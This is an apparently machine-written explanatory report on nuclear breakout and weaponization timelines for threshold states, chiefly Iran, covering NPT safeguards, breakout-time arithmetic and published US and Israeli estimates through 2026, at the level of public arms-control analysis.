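# AI and nuclear breakout timelines for threshold states

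## Threshold states and the stages between capability and a bomb

A threshold state is a country that could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly if its leaders chose to, but has not done so. Iran is the example most people have in mind. Other governments try to estimate how long such a country would need, because that limits the time they would have to stop it. A new question is whether artificial intelligence would help it finish sooner. The answer depends on the part of the work involved, and news reports often don't distinguish between the parts.

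### Fissile material, the treaty and the inspectors

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a weapon, and enrichment raises that share. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. The US Congressional Research Service briefing *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the usual enrichment levels as under 5% for power reactors, 20% for some research reactors, and about 90% for weapons, which is called weapon-grade. Centrifuges can produce all of these. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

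The same plants can supply a reactor or a bomb, so governments wanted a way to tell the two uses apart. Their main tool is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections, measurements, seals and cameras used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the safeguards, a role that the BBC's *Profile* of the agency traces to the treaty. Iran signed the treaty on July 1, 1968 and its safeguards agreement in 1974, according to USIP's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.

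Levite and Dalton (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines what it means to "manufacture" a weapon. The treaty also does not forbid a state to stockpile highly enriched uranium under safeguards, and a state can withdraw on ninety days' notice. The negotiators knew about these gaps, and many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an emergency. IAEA inspectors check whether a state's declarations about nuclear material are correct and complete, but they have no routine mandate to investigate warhead work or missiles.

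The agency measures nuclear material against the significant quantity, the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a first bomb. This is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium. Levite and Dalton call these figures conservative.

### Four durations

When a headline puts a country "weeks from a bomb", it could be referring to any of these:

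1. Breakout time is the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. It ends with material, not with a weapon. It depends on a state's enrichment capacity and on the uranium it has already enriched. For Iran, a State Department official put it at as little as one week in March 2022, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week" in May 2025.
2. Weaponization is the work of turning that material into a working explosive device or a missile warhead. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in April 2022 that Iran would need about a year for it. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, testified in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, and did not explain the assumptions behind the figure.
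3. The time to a deliverable warhead is longer again. The US estimates for Iran end at a device fit for a test explosion. Fitting a warhead to a missile, so that it survives the flight and works at the far end, comes on top.
4. The time to a bomb is the whole span from a political decision to a usable weapon, including both material production and weaponization. Its starting point is hard to date. Levite and Dalton note that technical steps can precede any formal decision, and that leaders may decide tacitly or lie about having decided.

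The time a state needs to build a bomb depends on whether it completes the first two stages in sequence or in parallel. If breakout takes time B and weaponization takes time W, a sequential program needs B + W, while a parallel one needs only the longer of the two, max(B, W). The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment to keep B at a year or more. US intelligence put W at about a year too and assumed the two stages would run in parallel, so the total was about one year rather than two. By spring 2022, B had fallen to about a week, while W was still a year by the State Department's figure. On the same parallel assumption, Iran was still about a year from a bomb.

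That is a simplification, since the last steps of weaponization cannot begin without the fissile material. But it shows that the time AI would save depends on which stage it speeds up and which stage is slowest. In May 2025, faster enrichment would have saved Iran almost no time, while cutting a month from weaponization would have shortened the total by nearly a month. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants that June may well have reversed this by making enrichment the slowest stage again.

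### What marks the threshold

Officials mean different things when they call Iran a threshold state. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio pointed to enrichment at 60%. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, spoke more generally of a country that has the capabilities and is "very close to getting there". Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that has deliberately put itself in a position to have its first explosive device about three to six months after deciding to build one.

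The second condition distinguishes threshold status from nuclear latency and hedging. Nuclear latency is capability that accumulates as a by-product of a civil or other military program, without any plan for a weapon. Hedging is the deliberate creation of an option that the state can still reverse, and threshold status is its most advanced form. Levite and Dalton use the following scale, with times they describe as rough.

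| Stage | What the state has | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, no weapons orientation | More than 2 years |
| Hedging | A deliberate, reversible option | More than 6 months |
| Threshold | Programs for fissile material and basic weaponization, options for delivery | 3–6 months |
| Device nearly ready | Finished components for a crude first weapon, improvised delivery | Weeks |
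| Weapons almost ready | Material cores and explosive packages, kept apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

To place a state on this scale, an analyst has to look at its fissile material, weaponization, delivery vehicles, military capacity to handle and use the weapons, and policy for holding the option in reserve. Most assessments measure only fissile material, because it is the hardest ingredient to do without, the easiest to count, and the one the IAEA inspects. Levite and Dalton think this shortcut can be very misleading. A state might have near-weapon-grade uranium but be well behind on the warhead, or have finished its warhead program but have no uranium to put in it.

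They doubt that anyone measures the rest objectively. Foreign experts usually come from states that already have the bomb and judge by their own practice, which may be decades old and more cautious than a newcomer's. People inside a program also err, often by underestimating the difficulty of what they have not yet tried. Iraqi nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible.

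A state can stay at the threshold for a long time. Some thirty states explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most stopped short or turned back. India exploded a device in 1974 and, on Levite and Dalton's reading, stayed at the threshold until it began making weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa passed through the threshold stage quickly. Waiting spares leaders a momentous decision and gives them something to trade. Sweden's exploration of the bomb in the 1950s, for example, brought it US civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection. Some leaders also expect the option to build a bomb to deter attack, an idea known as latent deterrence.

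### Four countries against the definition

Before June 2025, Iran easily met the material requirement for a threshold state. In November 2024 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that its stockpile, if further enriched, would be enough for "more than a dozen" weapons. Whether Iran had the skills is less clear. The Congressional Research Service reads IAEA reports as indicating that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design. Iran may have met the three-to-six-month mark if Milley's estimate of "several months" for weaponization was right, but not if the State Department's estimate of a year was. Levite and Dalton count Iran as having reached the threshold a few years before the 2025 strikes, which fits Milley's estimate better.

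Iran's intent was partly on record. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in July 2022 that Iran could make a bomb but had not decided whether to. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the program to a car, saying Iran had already made the engine and gearbox, each for its own purpose. US intelligence assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

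Japan has had much of the necessary technology, especially reprocessing, since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop weapons within months. They see little public evidence that it plans to, although the government is reviewing its long-standing non-nuclear principles. Capability and intent usually rise together, but not always, and Levite and Dalton's scale fits Japan poorly because it places states with no weapons orientation more than two years from a bomb.

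Many South Korean politicians openly call for "nuclear latency", meaning the capability to build weapons, which in Levite and Dalton's terms would be hedging or more. The country has a large nuclear power industry and builds its own missiles, but it lacks weapons-usable material, for reasons that are as much political as technical. The United States consented to Japanese enrichment and reprocessing in 1988 but had not given South Korea equivalent permission as of July 2026.

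Saudi Arabia's leaders have said that they would match an Iranian bomb, but the kingdom has no publicly known enrichment or reprocessing plant and no long-established nuclear industry to draw skilled people from. It is a hedger at most. Of the four states, it would have the most to learn, which is one reason not to assume that AI would help every aspiring state equally.

For a question about speed, capability is the part of the definition that does most of the work. Intent determines whether the clock starts.

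### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Vipin Narang sorts the ways states pursue nuclear weapons into hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. A hedger puts the pieces in place without deciding to build a weapon. The category is wide, and in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang lists Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran as hedgers. His later book splits hedging into three types, and the Arms Control Association's review of that book, *Seeking the Bomb*, draws the main line between hedgers and states in active pursuit.

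Sprinting means openly building a bomb as fast as the state's economy and scientists allow. It suits states that need not fear outside intervention, according to a review from NDU Press (2024). Hiding means pursuing the bomb in secret. Sheltered pursuit relies on a powerful patron that tolerates the program, as the United States tacitly did with Israel in the 1960s. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's summary, *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang regards hiders as especially disruptive because they either succeed and present the world with a finished weapon, or are discovered and a crisis follows.

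Published timelines mostly describe only one of the options open to a threshold state that stops hedging and decides to build a bomb. Breakout time assumes a race at known sites, which is close to sprinting. The alternative is sneak-out, building a bomb at secret sites. Levite and Dalton presume that sneak-out would take longer, but add that nobody can estimate the difference with much rigor. This limitation is serious for Iran. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US government has assessed in the past that Iran was more likely to produce material for a bomb at covert plants than at declared ones. The one-year breakout estimate behind the 2015 deal covered only the declared plants. Neither Washington nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of covert production.

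### Iran's program in dates

- August 2002: Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group reveal a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, an event listed in ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026).
- End of 2003: Iran's organized weapons work stops. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA found a coordinated effort before this date and some activities after it, none of them beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills. It had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009. US intelligence also dates the halt to late 2003.
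- July 2015: Iran and six world powers agree the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which caps enrichment and the uranium stockpile in return for relief from sanctions.
- May 8, 2018: President Donald Trump withdraws the United States from the deal. Iran begins to exceed its limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it ends the extra monitoring that the deal required.
- April 16, 2021: Iran starts enriching uranium to 60%.
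- June 13, 2025: Israel attacks Iran's nuclear sites. In a 12-day campaign Israel and the United States destroy or badly damage most of the enrichment plants. Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites in November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).
- February 28, 2026: The United States and Israel go to war with Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The 2025 US judgment that Iran was not building a bomb had rested partly on Khamenei's not having reauthorized the program suspended in 2003. Mojtaba Khamenei, a son, succeeds him in March.
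- April 8, 2026: The United States and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire. In June they sign a memorandum in which Iran reaffirms that it will not develop nuclear weapons. Fighting escalates again in July, and by late August the talks have stalled, as Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records.
- October 2026: Fighting continues at a lower level. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) describes the war's effect on the nuclear sites as unclear.

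## How breakout time is calculated

Breakout time is a ratio. An analyst works out how much enrichment a state still has to do to get one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium, then divides that by how much its centrifuges can do in a week:

breakout time in weeks = enrichment work still needed ÷ work the available centrifuges do per week

Separative work units measure the effort of separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Analysts use them for both the enrichment work still needed for a bomb and the work a state's centrifuges do per week. The work still needed depends on how much uranium the state has, how enriched it already is, and how much a bomb requires. The work done per week depends on the number of working centrifuges and the output of each. An analyst may then add setup time, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can't immediately switch to weapon-grade uranium.

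Some of these inputs are public and others are guesses. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), the output of Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, is fairly well known from more than a decade of IAEA reports, and the United States reportedly ran its own IR-1s to check. Iran's newer models have no comparable public record. Analysts also have to guess how many centrifuges would break during a rushed breakout. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) notes that experts who start from the same numbers get different answers, as did the governments negotiating with Iran at the time.

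### Why 60% is most of the way to 90%

By the time uranium reaches 60% enrichment, much more than two-thirds of the work of bringing it to weapon-grade is done. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment consists of removing the others.

| Enrichment level | Uranium-235 atoms | Other uranium atoms left |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 7 | 993 |
| 5% | 7 | 133 |
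| 20% | 7 | 28 |
| 60% | 7 | about 5 |
| 90% | 7 | about 1 |

Enriching a sample of 1,000 natural uranium atoms to 20% means removing 965 unwanted atoms, while going from 60% to 90% means removing only about four. This count is simplified, because real centrifuges also discard some uranium-235 and the work is not strictly proportional to the atoms removed, but it correctly shows that most of the work comes early. The Arms Control Association estimates that enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of enriching to 90%. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators in May 2026 that a country at 60% is "way more than 90 per cent of the way there", as quoted in IANS's *Iran 'weeks away' from nuclear threshold, warns US*.

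A state that stockpiles 60% uranium has already done most of the enrichment needed for a breakout. Iran did this openly, at plants that inspectors visited.

### Where "ten bombs" comes from

In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The rest is arithmetic:

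- 440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235
- 264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* rounds this to ten bombs, as other news reports do. It is an upper figure, because uranium enriched "up to 60%" may include some less enriched material, and further enrichment would lose a little of the uranium-235. It also describes the stock just before the bombing, and inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since.

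The 440.9 kg is the weight of the uranium alone. Iran keeps it as uranium hexafluoride gas, which weighs about 50% more. Mistaking 440.9 kg for the weight of the gas would give an estimate of only about seven bombs.

US intelligence's 2024 estimate of "more than a dozen" weapons was made when the stock of 60% uranium was smaller, but it covered the total stockpile, including less enriched material. In June 2025 that material included 184.1 kg at up to 20%, enough for at most another one and a half significant quantities, and about six tonnes at up to 5%. This material takes much more work to enrich, so it affects the possible size of an arsenal but hardly changes the time to a first bomb.

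The 25 kg in the second step is a convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects that it is commonly called the minimum for a bomb. The IAEA defines it only as an approximate amount, and the figure includes an allowance for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary, and its figure for plutonium is half the IAEA's. Moore adds that the IAEA would find it hard to adopt a lower figure. Halving the quantity for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money.

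Analysts differ in how they apply the 25 kg convention. The IAEA counts 25 kg of contained uranium-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Crisis Group and others count 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which lowers the requirement by a tenth.

A larger disagreement is over which enrichment level marks the end of breakout. Uranium at 60% already counts as highly enriched, so the IAEA measures it in significant quantities without assuming further enrichment. In *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, a threat index from the US think tank Institute for Science and International Security, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues argue that Iran's breakout time fell to zero in 2022. By then, they say, Iran had enough 60% uranium to make a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. US officials have continued to define breakout as the time needed to produce weapon-grade uranium.

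### The published figures for Iran

- **Before the interim deal of 2013:** two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association. US Secretary of State John Kerry said "about two months" and promised that a final agreement would raise this to "a minimum of a year", as FPRI (2015) records.
- **2015 deal:** one year or longer for Iran's declared program, for the first ten years, in the account that Brookings (2015) published that July. The time for plutonium was far longer. The US director of national intelligence gave a similar assessment in January 2019, when Iran was still keeping to the limits.
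- **June 2020:** three to six months, after a year of Iranian breaches.
- **March 2022:** as little as one week, according to the State Department official cited earlier.
- **February 2023:** "about 12 days", from Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official. Kahl put the 2018 figure at about 12 months, as Good Morning America reported.
- **March 2023:** less than two weeks, from General Milley, in testimony excerpted in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Comments*.
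- **September 2023:** 12 days, from the Institute for Science and International Security. Bernard, in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, reported the estimate, which also gave Iran enough for six weapons within a month.
- **July 2024:** "probably one or two weeks", from Secretary of State Antony Blinken, in the US Department of State's *Secretary Antony J. Blinken At Aspen Security Forum Fireside Chat* (2024).
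- **March 2025:** "presumably less than one week", down from 10–15 days. The head of US Strategic Command, Cotton (2025), in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, gave the Senate these figures.
- **May 2025:** "probably less than one week", in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025).
- **June 10, 2025:** roughly one week, from General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, the US commander for the Middle East, three days before Israel attacked.

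Nearly all of the fall in breakout time came between 2019 and early 2022. After that, the figures varied between one and two weeks with no consistent trend. The official figure for March 2022 ("as little as one week") is shorter than the one for February 2023 ("about 12 days"), although Iran's stock grew in between. This is partly because the first is the bottom of a range, while the second sounds like a central estimate. Differences of a few days probably reflect the assumptions behind the figures at least as much as anything Iran did.

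### How each input changes the result

The 2013 and 2015 agreements changed both parts of the ratio. Before them, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas at 20%, nearly enough for a bomb once enriched further. Under the agreements, it diluted or converted the 20% material, kept no more than 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, and cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000. Halving the number of centrifuges would by itself have doubled the breakout time, to between four and six months. The rest of the increase to a year came mostly from the change in the stockpile, since Iran would have had to start from barely enriched uranium.

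After 2019 Iran reversed both changes. By June 2025 it had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges, about four times the 2015 limit. That increase alone would have cut breakout time from a year to about three months. Breakout time fell to under a week because Iran also had more productive centrifuges and a supply of 60% enriched uranium to feed into them.

Iran also gained experience that no agreement can remove. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the 2015 limits would have lengthened its breakout time again, but to less than a year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges.

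The table below applies the same changes to two imaginary programs, one a year from breakout and one a week from it.

| Change | Starting at 52 weeks | Starting at 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Half the centrifuges survive | 104 weeks | 2 weeks |
| A tenth of the centrifuges survive | 10 years | 10 weeks |
| Setup takes one week | 53 weeks | 2 weeks |
| A bomb needs a quarter more material | 65 weeks | about 9 days |
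| The state wants two bombs' worth | 104 weeks | 2 weeks |

A week of setup would have changed the estimate by only 2% in 2015, so analysts could ignore it, but by 2025 it would have doubled the estimate. Breakdowns, delays in moving material and anything else that takes a fixed number of days also matter more as the ratio shrinks. The estimate therefore depends increasingly on inputs that nobody outside the program can observe.

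The 25 kg already includes an allowance for losses, so an analyst who adds another should have a reason. One reason, given by the Arms Control Association, is that Iran has never built a nuclear device and might waste more material on a first attempt than the allowance covers.

Once a state has enough 60% uranium for its first bomb, adding more mainly increases the number of bombs that can follow. In September 2023 the institute's total for the first month was one bomb higher than in May, although the 60% stock had grown only slightly.

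The June 2025 strikes mainly reduced the number of centrifuges. If no centrifuges work, the calculation gives no finite breakout time, however much 60% uranium the state holds. In May 2026, Wright told senators that Iran was "a small number of weeks" from weapon-grade uranium (Air Force Times, 2026), although US and Iranian officials said that year that Iran had not resumed enriching. Wright's figure can hold only if Iran can recover its uranium and has enough centrifuges somewhere to process it. This is possible, because Albright and colleagues had warned before the strikes that Iran was making centrifuges outside the IAEA's monitoring. But Wright's estimate depends on these conditions, whereas the estimates of early 2025 rested on plants that inspectors had recently visited.

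### Objections to the measure

Breakout time became prominent because it suited negotiators. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was a useful way to quantify US goals and structure talks about enrichment. It gave negotiators an unclassified number that changed when they adjusted the limits on centrifuges or uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security defended it as a way to compare negotiating positions and assess whether other governments would have time to respond. Most critics accept these uses but object to treating the number as a forecast.

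The calculation assumes that a state has decided to build a bomb, which it may never do. This caused confusion in June 2025, when President Trump said that Iran was weeks from a bomb while the director of national intelligence had reported no decision to build one. An analyst told PolitiFact that both could be true, since one statement was about capability and the other about intent. Iran's record is also evidence against the idea that a short breakout time tempts a state to build a bomb. Crisis Group noted in 2015 that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without Iran rushing to build one. It was one or two weeks from 2022 until the June 2025 strikes, and Iran did not rush to build one then either.

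Most estimates also assume that nothing goes wrong. Crisis Group complained that they usually left out the technical problems Iran's program had had for a decade. Another Brookings article adds that the scenario requires leaders reckless enough to risk military strikes. A government deciding how closely to watch has good reason to calculate the fastest plausible case, but that case is a poor guide to how long a breakout would probably take.

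Breakout time counts the material for only one bomb, but a state that wants to test a device needs enough for at least two, and one that wants a deterrent needs several more. This was a strong objection in 2015, when each extra bomb would have added months, but a much weaker one by 2025. Eisenstadt (2024), in *If Iran Gets the Bomb*, estimated that Iran would need about a week to produce the first bomb's material and three months to produce enough for about a dozen. Kurilla estimated enough for up to ten in three weeks. The estimates differ partly because the 60% stock had grown and partly, no doubt, because their assumptions differed. Either way, waiting for a second and third bomb's material would no longer have delayed Iran much.

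The objection that has held up best is that the published figures leave out sneak-out, the secret route to a weapon. Crisis Group lists North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania as countries that took this route, with varying success, and notes that Iran built both of its main enrichment sites covertly. The same ratio applies to a secret plant, but outsiders don't have the numbers to calculate it.

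Journalists often report breakout time as the time needed to build a bomb. Bernard's article correctly explains that the September 2023 estimate of 12 days was for weapon-grade uranium, but its headline refers to a "Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days". VOA wrote in December 2024 that US officials had warned of a nuclear warhead in one to two weeks, although Blinken had distinguished the material from the weapon that July. The Jerusalem Post reported Kurilla's one-week estimate as the time to a finished weapon. Officials sometimes add to the confusion by saying "weapons" when they mean material for weapons. Before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence estimated that producing the uranium and building a bomb would take around three to six months in total, according to sources quoted in the Miami Herald.

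## How long it takes to turn weapon-grade uranium into a weapon

In early 2025, US officials thought Iran could produce a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium in about a week. Estimates of how long it would need to build a weapon ranged from days to years. Inspectors had been measuring Iran's uranium for two decades, but nobody outside Iran had a comparable record of its work on a weapon. In Bateman and Acton's *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the physicist James Acton, who has worked in nuclear policy for more than twenty years, says he doesn't know how close Iran is to a working design.

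### What the work consists of

Public official assessments describe weaponization only in outline. A state needs a design, non-nuclear parts such as explosives and electronics, and a metal core made from the fissile material. It then has to assemble the device and gain some assurance that it will work. To put the device on a missile, the state also has to make it small and sturdy enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's reading of IAEA reports, Iran lacks a suitable detonation system and may have too little experience with uranium metal.

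Most of this work can start before the state has any weapon-grade uranium. Acton says that only making the core and assembling the device have to wait. David Albright and Sarah Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security broadly agree, and accept in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article* (2025) that many of the steps can come before or during enrichment to weapon grade.

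It therefore helps to split weaponization into preparation, which takes time P, and finishing, which takes time F and needs the uranium. With B as breakout time:

time to a bomb = max(B, P) + F

This is more exact than taking the longer of breakout and weaponization. It also shows that the time between having the uranium and having the bomb is a poor measure of how hard weaponization is. Two equally skilled programs might each need five months to prepare and one month to finish. If the first takes two years to enrich its uranium, it will have a bomb one month after the uranium is ready, because the preparation is already done. If the second enriches its uranium in a week, it will have a bomb almost six months after the uranium is ready. Iran in early 2025 was in the second program's position.

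Albright and Burkhard estimated in January 2025 that Iran could build a crude weapon about six months after deciding to. They thought that even if Iran spent the first four months on preparation, it would need at least six to ten weeks to finish the weapon once it had the weapon-grade uranium.

### Why estimates run from days to years

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, gave the shortest estimate. Before the June 2025 strikes, it judged that Iran could build a crude device in 15 days, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. One of the longest estimates appears in *Detecting and Halting an Iranian Weaponization Effort* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which argues for maximum pressure on Iran. The paper cites reports that the United States and Israel expected a device to take at least a year and a missile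 warhead two years more.

| Who made the estimate | When | What Iran would have at the end | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department official | April 2022 | A device fit for a test explosion | About a year |
| General Mark Milley | March 2023 | An "actual nuclear weapon" | Several months |
| Albright and Burkhard | January 2025 | A crude device, too large for a missile | About six months |
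| United States and Israel, reported by FDD | February 2025 | A nuclear device | At least a year |
| United States and Israel, reported by FDD | February 2025 | A missile warhead | Two years after the device |
| US intelligence, reported by CSIS | Before June 2025 | A deliverable weapon | At least three months |
| Mossad, reported by CSIS | Before June 2025 | A crude device | 15 days |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from analysts timing different endpoints. According to CSIS, US and Israeli figures differ because American analysts tend to count until a state can deliver a weapon, while Israeli analysts tend to count until it has a rudimentary device. The meaning of "deliverable" also varies, since an aircraft can carry a device that is too large for a missile. An estimate of three months for a deliverable weapon therefore doesn't necessarily contradict one of three years for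 a missile warhead.

The reliability a government demands can matter even more. South Africa assembled a nuclear device in November 1979. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that the state arms company Armscor later said the device was not "qualified", meaning nobody could be sure enough that it would explode when intended or that it wouldn't explode by accident. Armscor completed its first qualified model in August 1987, almost eight years later. A government that wants a single test explosion can accept more risk than an air force that stores weapons. FDD thought in early 2025 that Iran probably had the know-how for a weapon but lacked confidence in some of the components. If so, Iran's timeline would depend heavily on how much doubt its leaders would tolerate.

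Analysts also disagree about how much of the weapons work Iran had already done. Its organized weapons program, the Amad Plan, aimed to build five weapons by 2003. According to FDD's account of the Iranian files that Israel seized in 2018, by the middle of 2003 the program had no weapon-grade uranium and was behind on the weapons work too. The State Department's estimate of a year allowed for "assessed knowledge gaps" and assumed Iran's "fastest reasonable path" to closing them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* judges that Iran is closer to being able to build weapons than it was in 2003, and finds no evidence that the weapons work ever stopped. US intelligence, however, says that Iran halted the work in 2003. Analysts who believe it continued will assume that less preparation remains.

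Iran's ability to build a weapon could also decline. In October 2024 Israel destroyed a building at the Parchin military complex where it suspected that Iran had resumed weapons-related experiments. Israel has also killed leading nuclear scientists, which Albright thinks has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

Finally, technical estimates usually leave out interference. Acton guessed in June 2026 that Iran could build a bomb in less than a year, possibly much less, if it knew nobody would attack the program. He expects a real attempt to take longer, because Iran would have to proceed cautiously to avoid being bombed. He put the odds of an Iranian nuclear weapon within three years at 50%. That forecast accounts for the chance that Iran never decides to build one, so it doesn't conflict with his technical estimate.

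### The reported search for a shortcut

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) assessed that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" but had done things that "better position it to produce one, if it so chooses". USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* reprints the assessment, which ODNI released on December 5, 2024, with a cut-off date of September 26.

For several years ODNI also wrote that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, but it dropped that sentence during 2024. According to FDD, US and Israeli intelligence reportedly noticed around March of that year that Iranian scientists were doing computer simulations and metallurgical work that could help with a weapon. The scientists may have been acting without official direction.

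In the New York Times on February 3, 2025, Sanger and Barnes (2025), in *Iran Is Developing Plans for Faster, Cruder Weapon, U.S. Concludes*, reported that a team of Iranian scientists and weapons engineers was exploring a quicker way to turn the country's enriched uranium into a weapon. The United States and Israel then estimated that this step would take one to two years. The team was considering an older type of design that might cut the time to a few months, but that Iran could not shrink to fit a ballistic missile. FDD points out that the report gave no details of what the team was doing.

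Semafor's *Weakened Iran may be accelerating its nuclear plans* says the presumed motive is to deter a US or Israeli attack. Iran International's *Iran secretly looking for shortcut to build atomic bomb in months* (2025) says the shorter timeline would apply only if Iran decided to build a weapon. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025), a recorded online discussion, Albright recalls Israeli officials telling him that Iran was mostly preparing to build weapons, partly by shortening the timelines, and had not decided to go ahead.

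ODNI's finding and the Times report are therefore compatible. The reported team would have been reducing P, the preparation time, before any decision to build a weapon. But if the report was right, the statement that Iran was not building a weapon had become less reassuring than in 2022, because other governments would have less time to react if Iran decided to build one.

A crude device that didn't fit on a missile would have limited military use. FDD argues that it could still be enough politically, because a single underground test would establish Iran as a nuclear power. Foreign governments could not then rule out that Iran had more weapons to use if attacked.

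### The US timeline after the strikes

Before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated that building a bomb would take three to six months. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to about nine months to a year, according to three people familiar with the assessments. Reuters reported on May 4, 2026, that two months of war that year had not changed the estimate.

Some accounts give a different figure for the period before the strikes. Iran Watch's summary of Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, gives nine months before the strikes and one year after. In the full Reuters text, both figures are estimates for after the strikes, the two ends of a single range, and Iran Watch seems to have mistaken them for a before and an after. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back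 Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) correctly gives three to six months as the earlier estimate, but garbles the later one by writing that the strikes pushed the timeline back "from about nine months to a year".

Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran depend on which figures are used. The Iran Watch figures imply a delay of three months. The Reuters figures imply three to nine months, which would roughly double or triple the time Iran would need. Both are far below the setback of up to two years that the Pentagon claimed in 2025. That upper figure is more than double the longest delay implied by the Reuters figures. Middle East Eye calls it double the Reuters figure, but it is comparing the Pentagon's estimate of the delay with Reuters' estimate of the total time Iran would need.

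The estimate of three to six months is also shorter than the one to two years that the Times reported in February 2025. US analysts may have started to consider the crude route Iran's most likely one, or the two reports may describe different kinds of device. The Reuters sources didn't explain the difference between the estimates.

They also didn't say which stage now takes longest. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Iran would need one to three months to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb if it could still reach its enriched uranium, and at least six to twelve months if the more highly enriched stock was destroyed or out of reach. Both scenarios assume that Iran had undeclared centrifuges in storage. In the first, enrichment would account for only a small part of the estimated nine months to a year and weaponization would still be the slowest stage, so the strikes must have delayed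 the weapons work as well. In the second, enrichment alone could explain the whole estimate.

The war of 2026 made so little difference for several reasons. US forces concentrated on conventional military targets, Iran's leaders, and its arms industry, although Israel did hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Few major nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, told Reuters that Iran still had all of its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably deep underground where US bombs could not reach it.

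Some experts think the official estimate understates the damage. In Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), Albright calls the campaign "very successful" in technical terms and says it badly damaged parts of a secret weaponization effort as well as the centrifuge program. But Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the New York Times that "the capability is largely still there," as quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The Reuters estimate dates from before the fighting escalated again in July.

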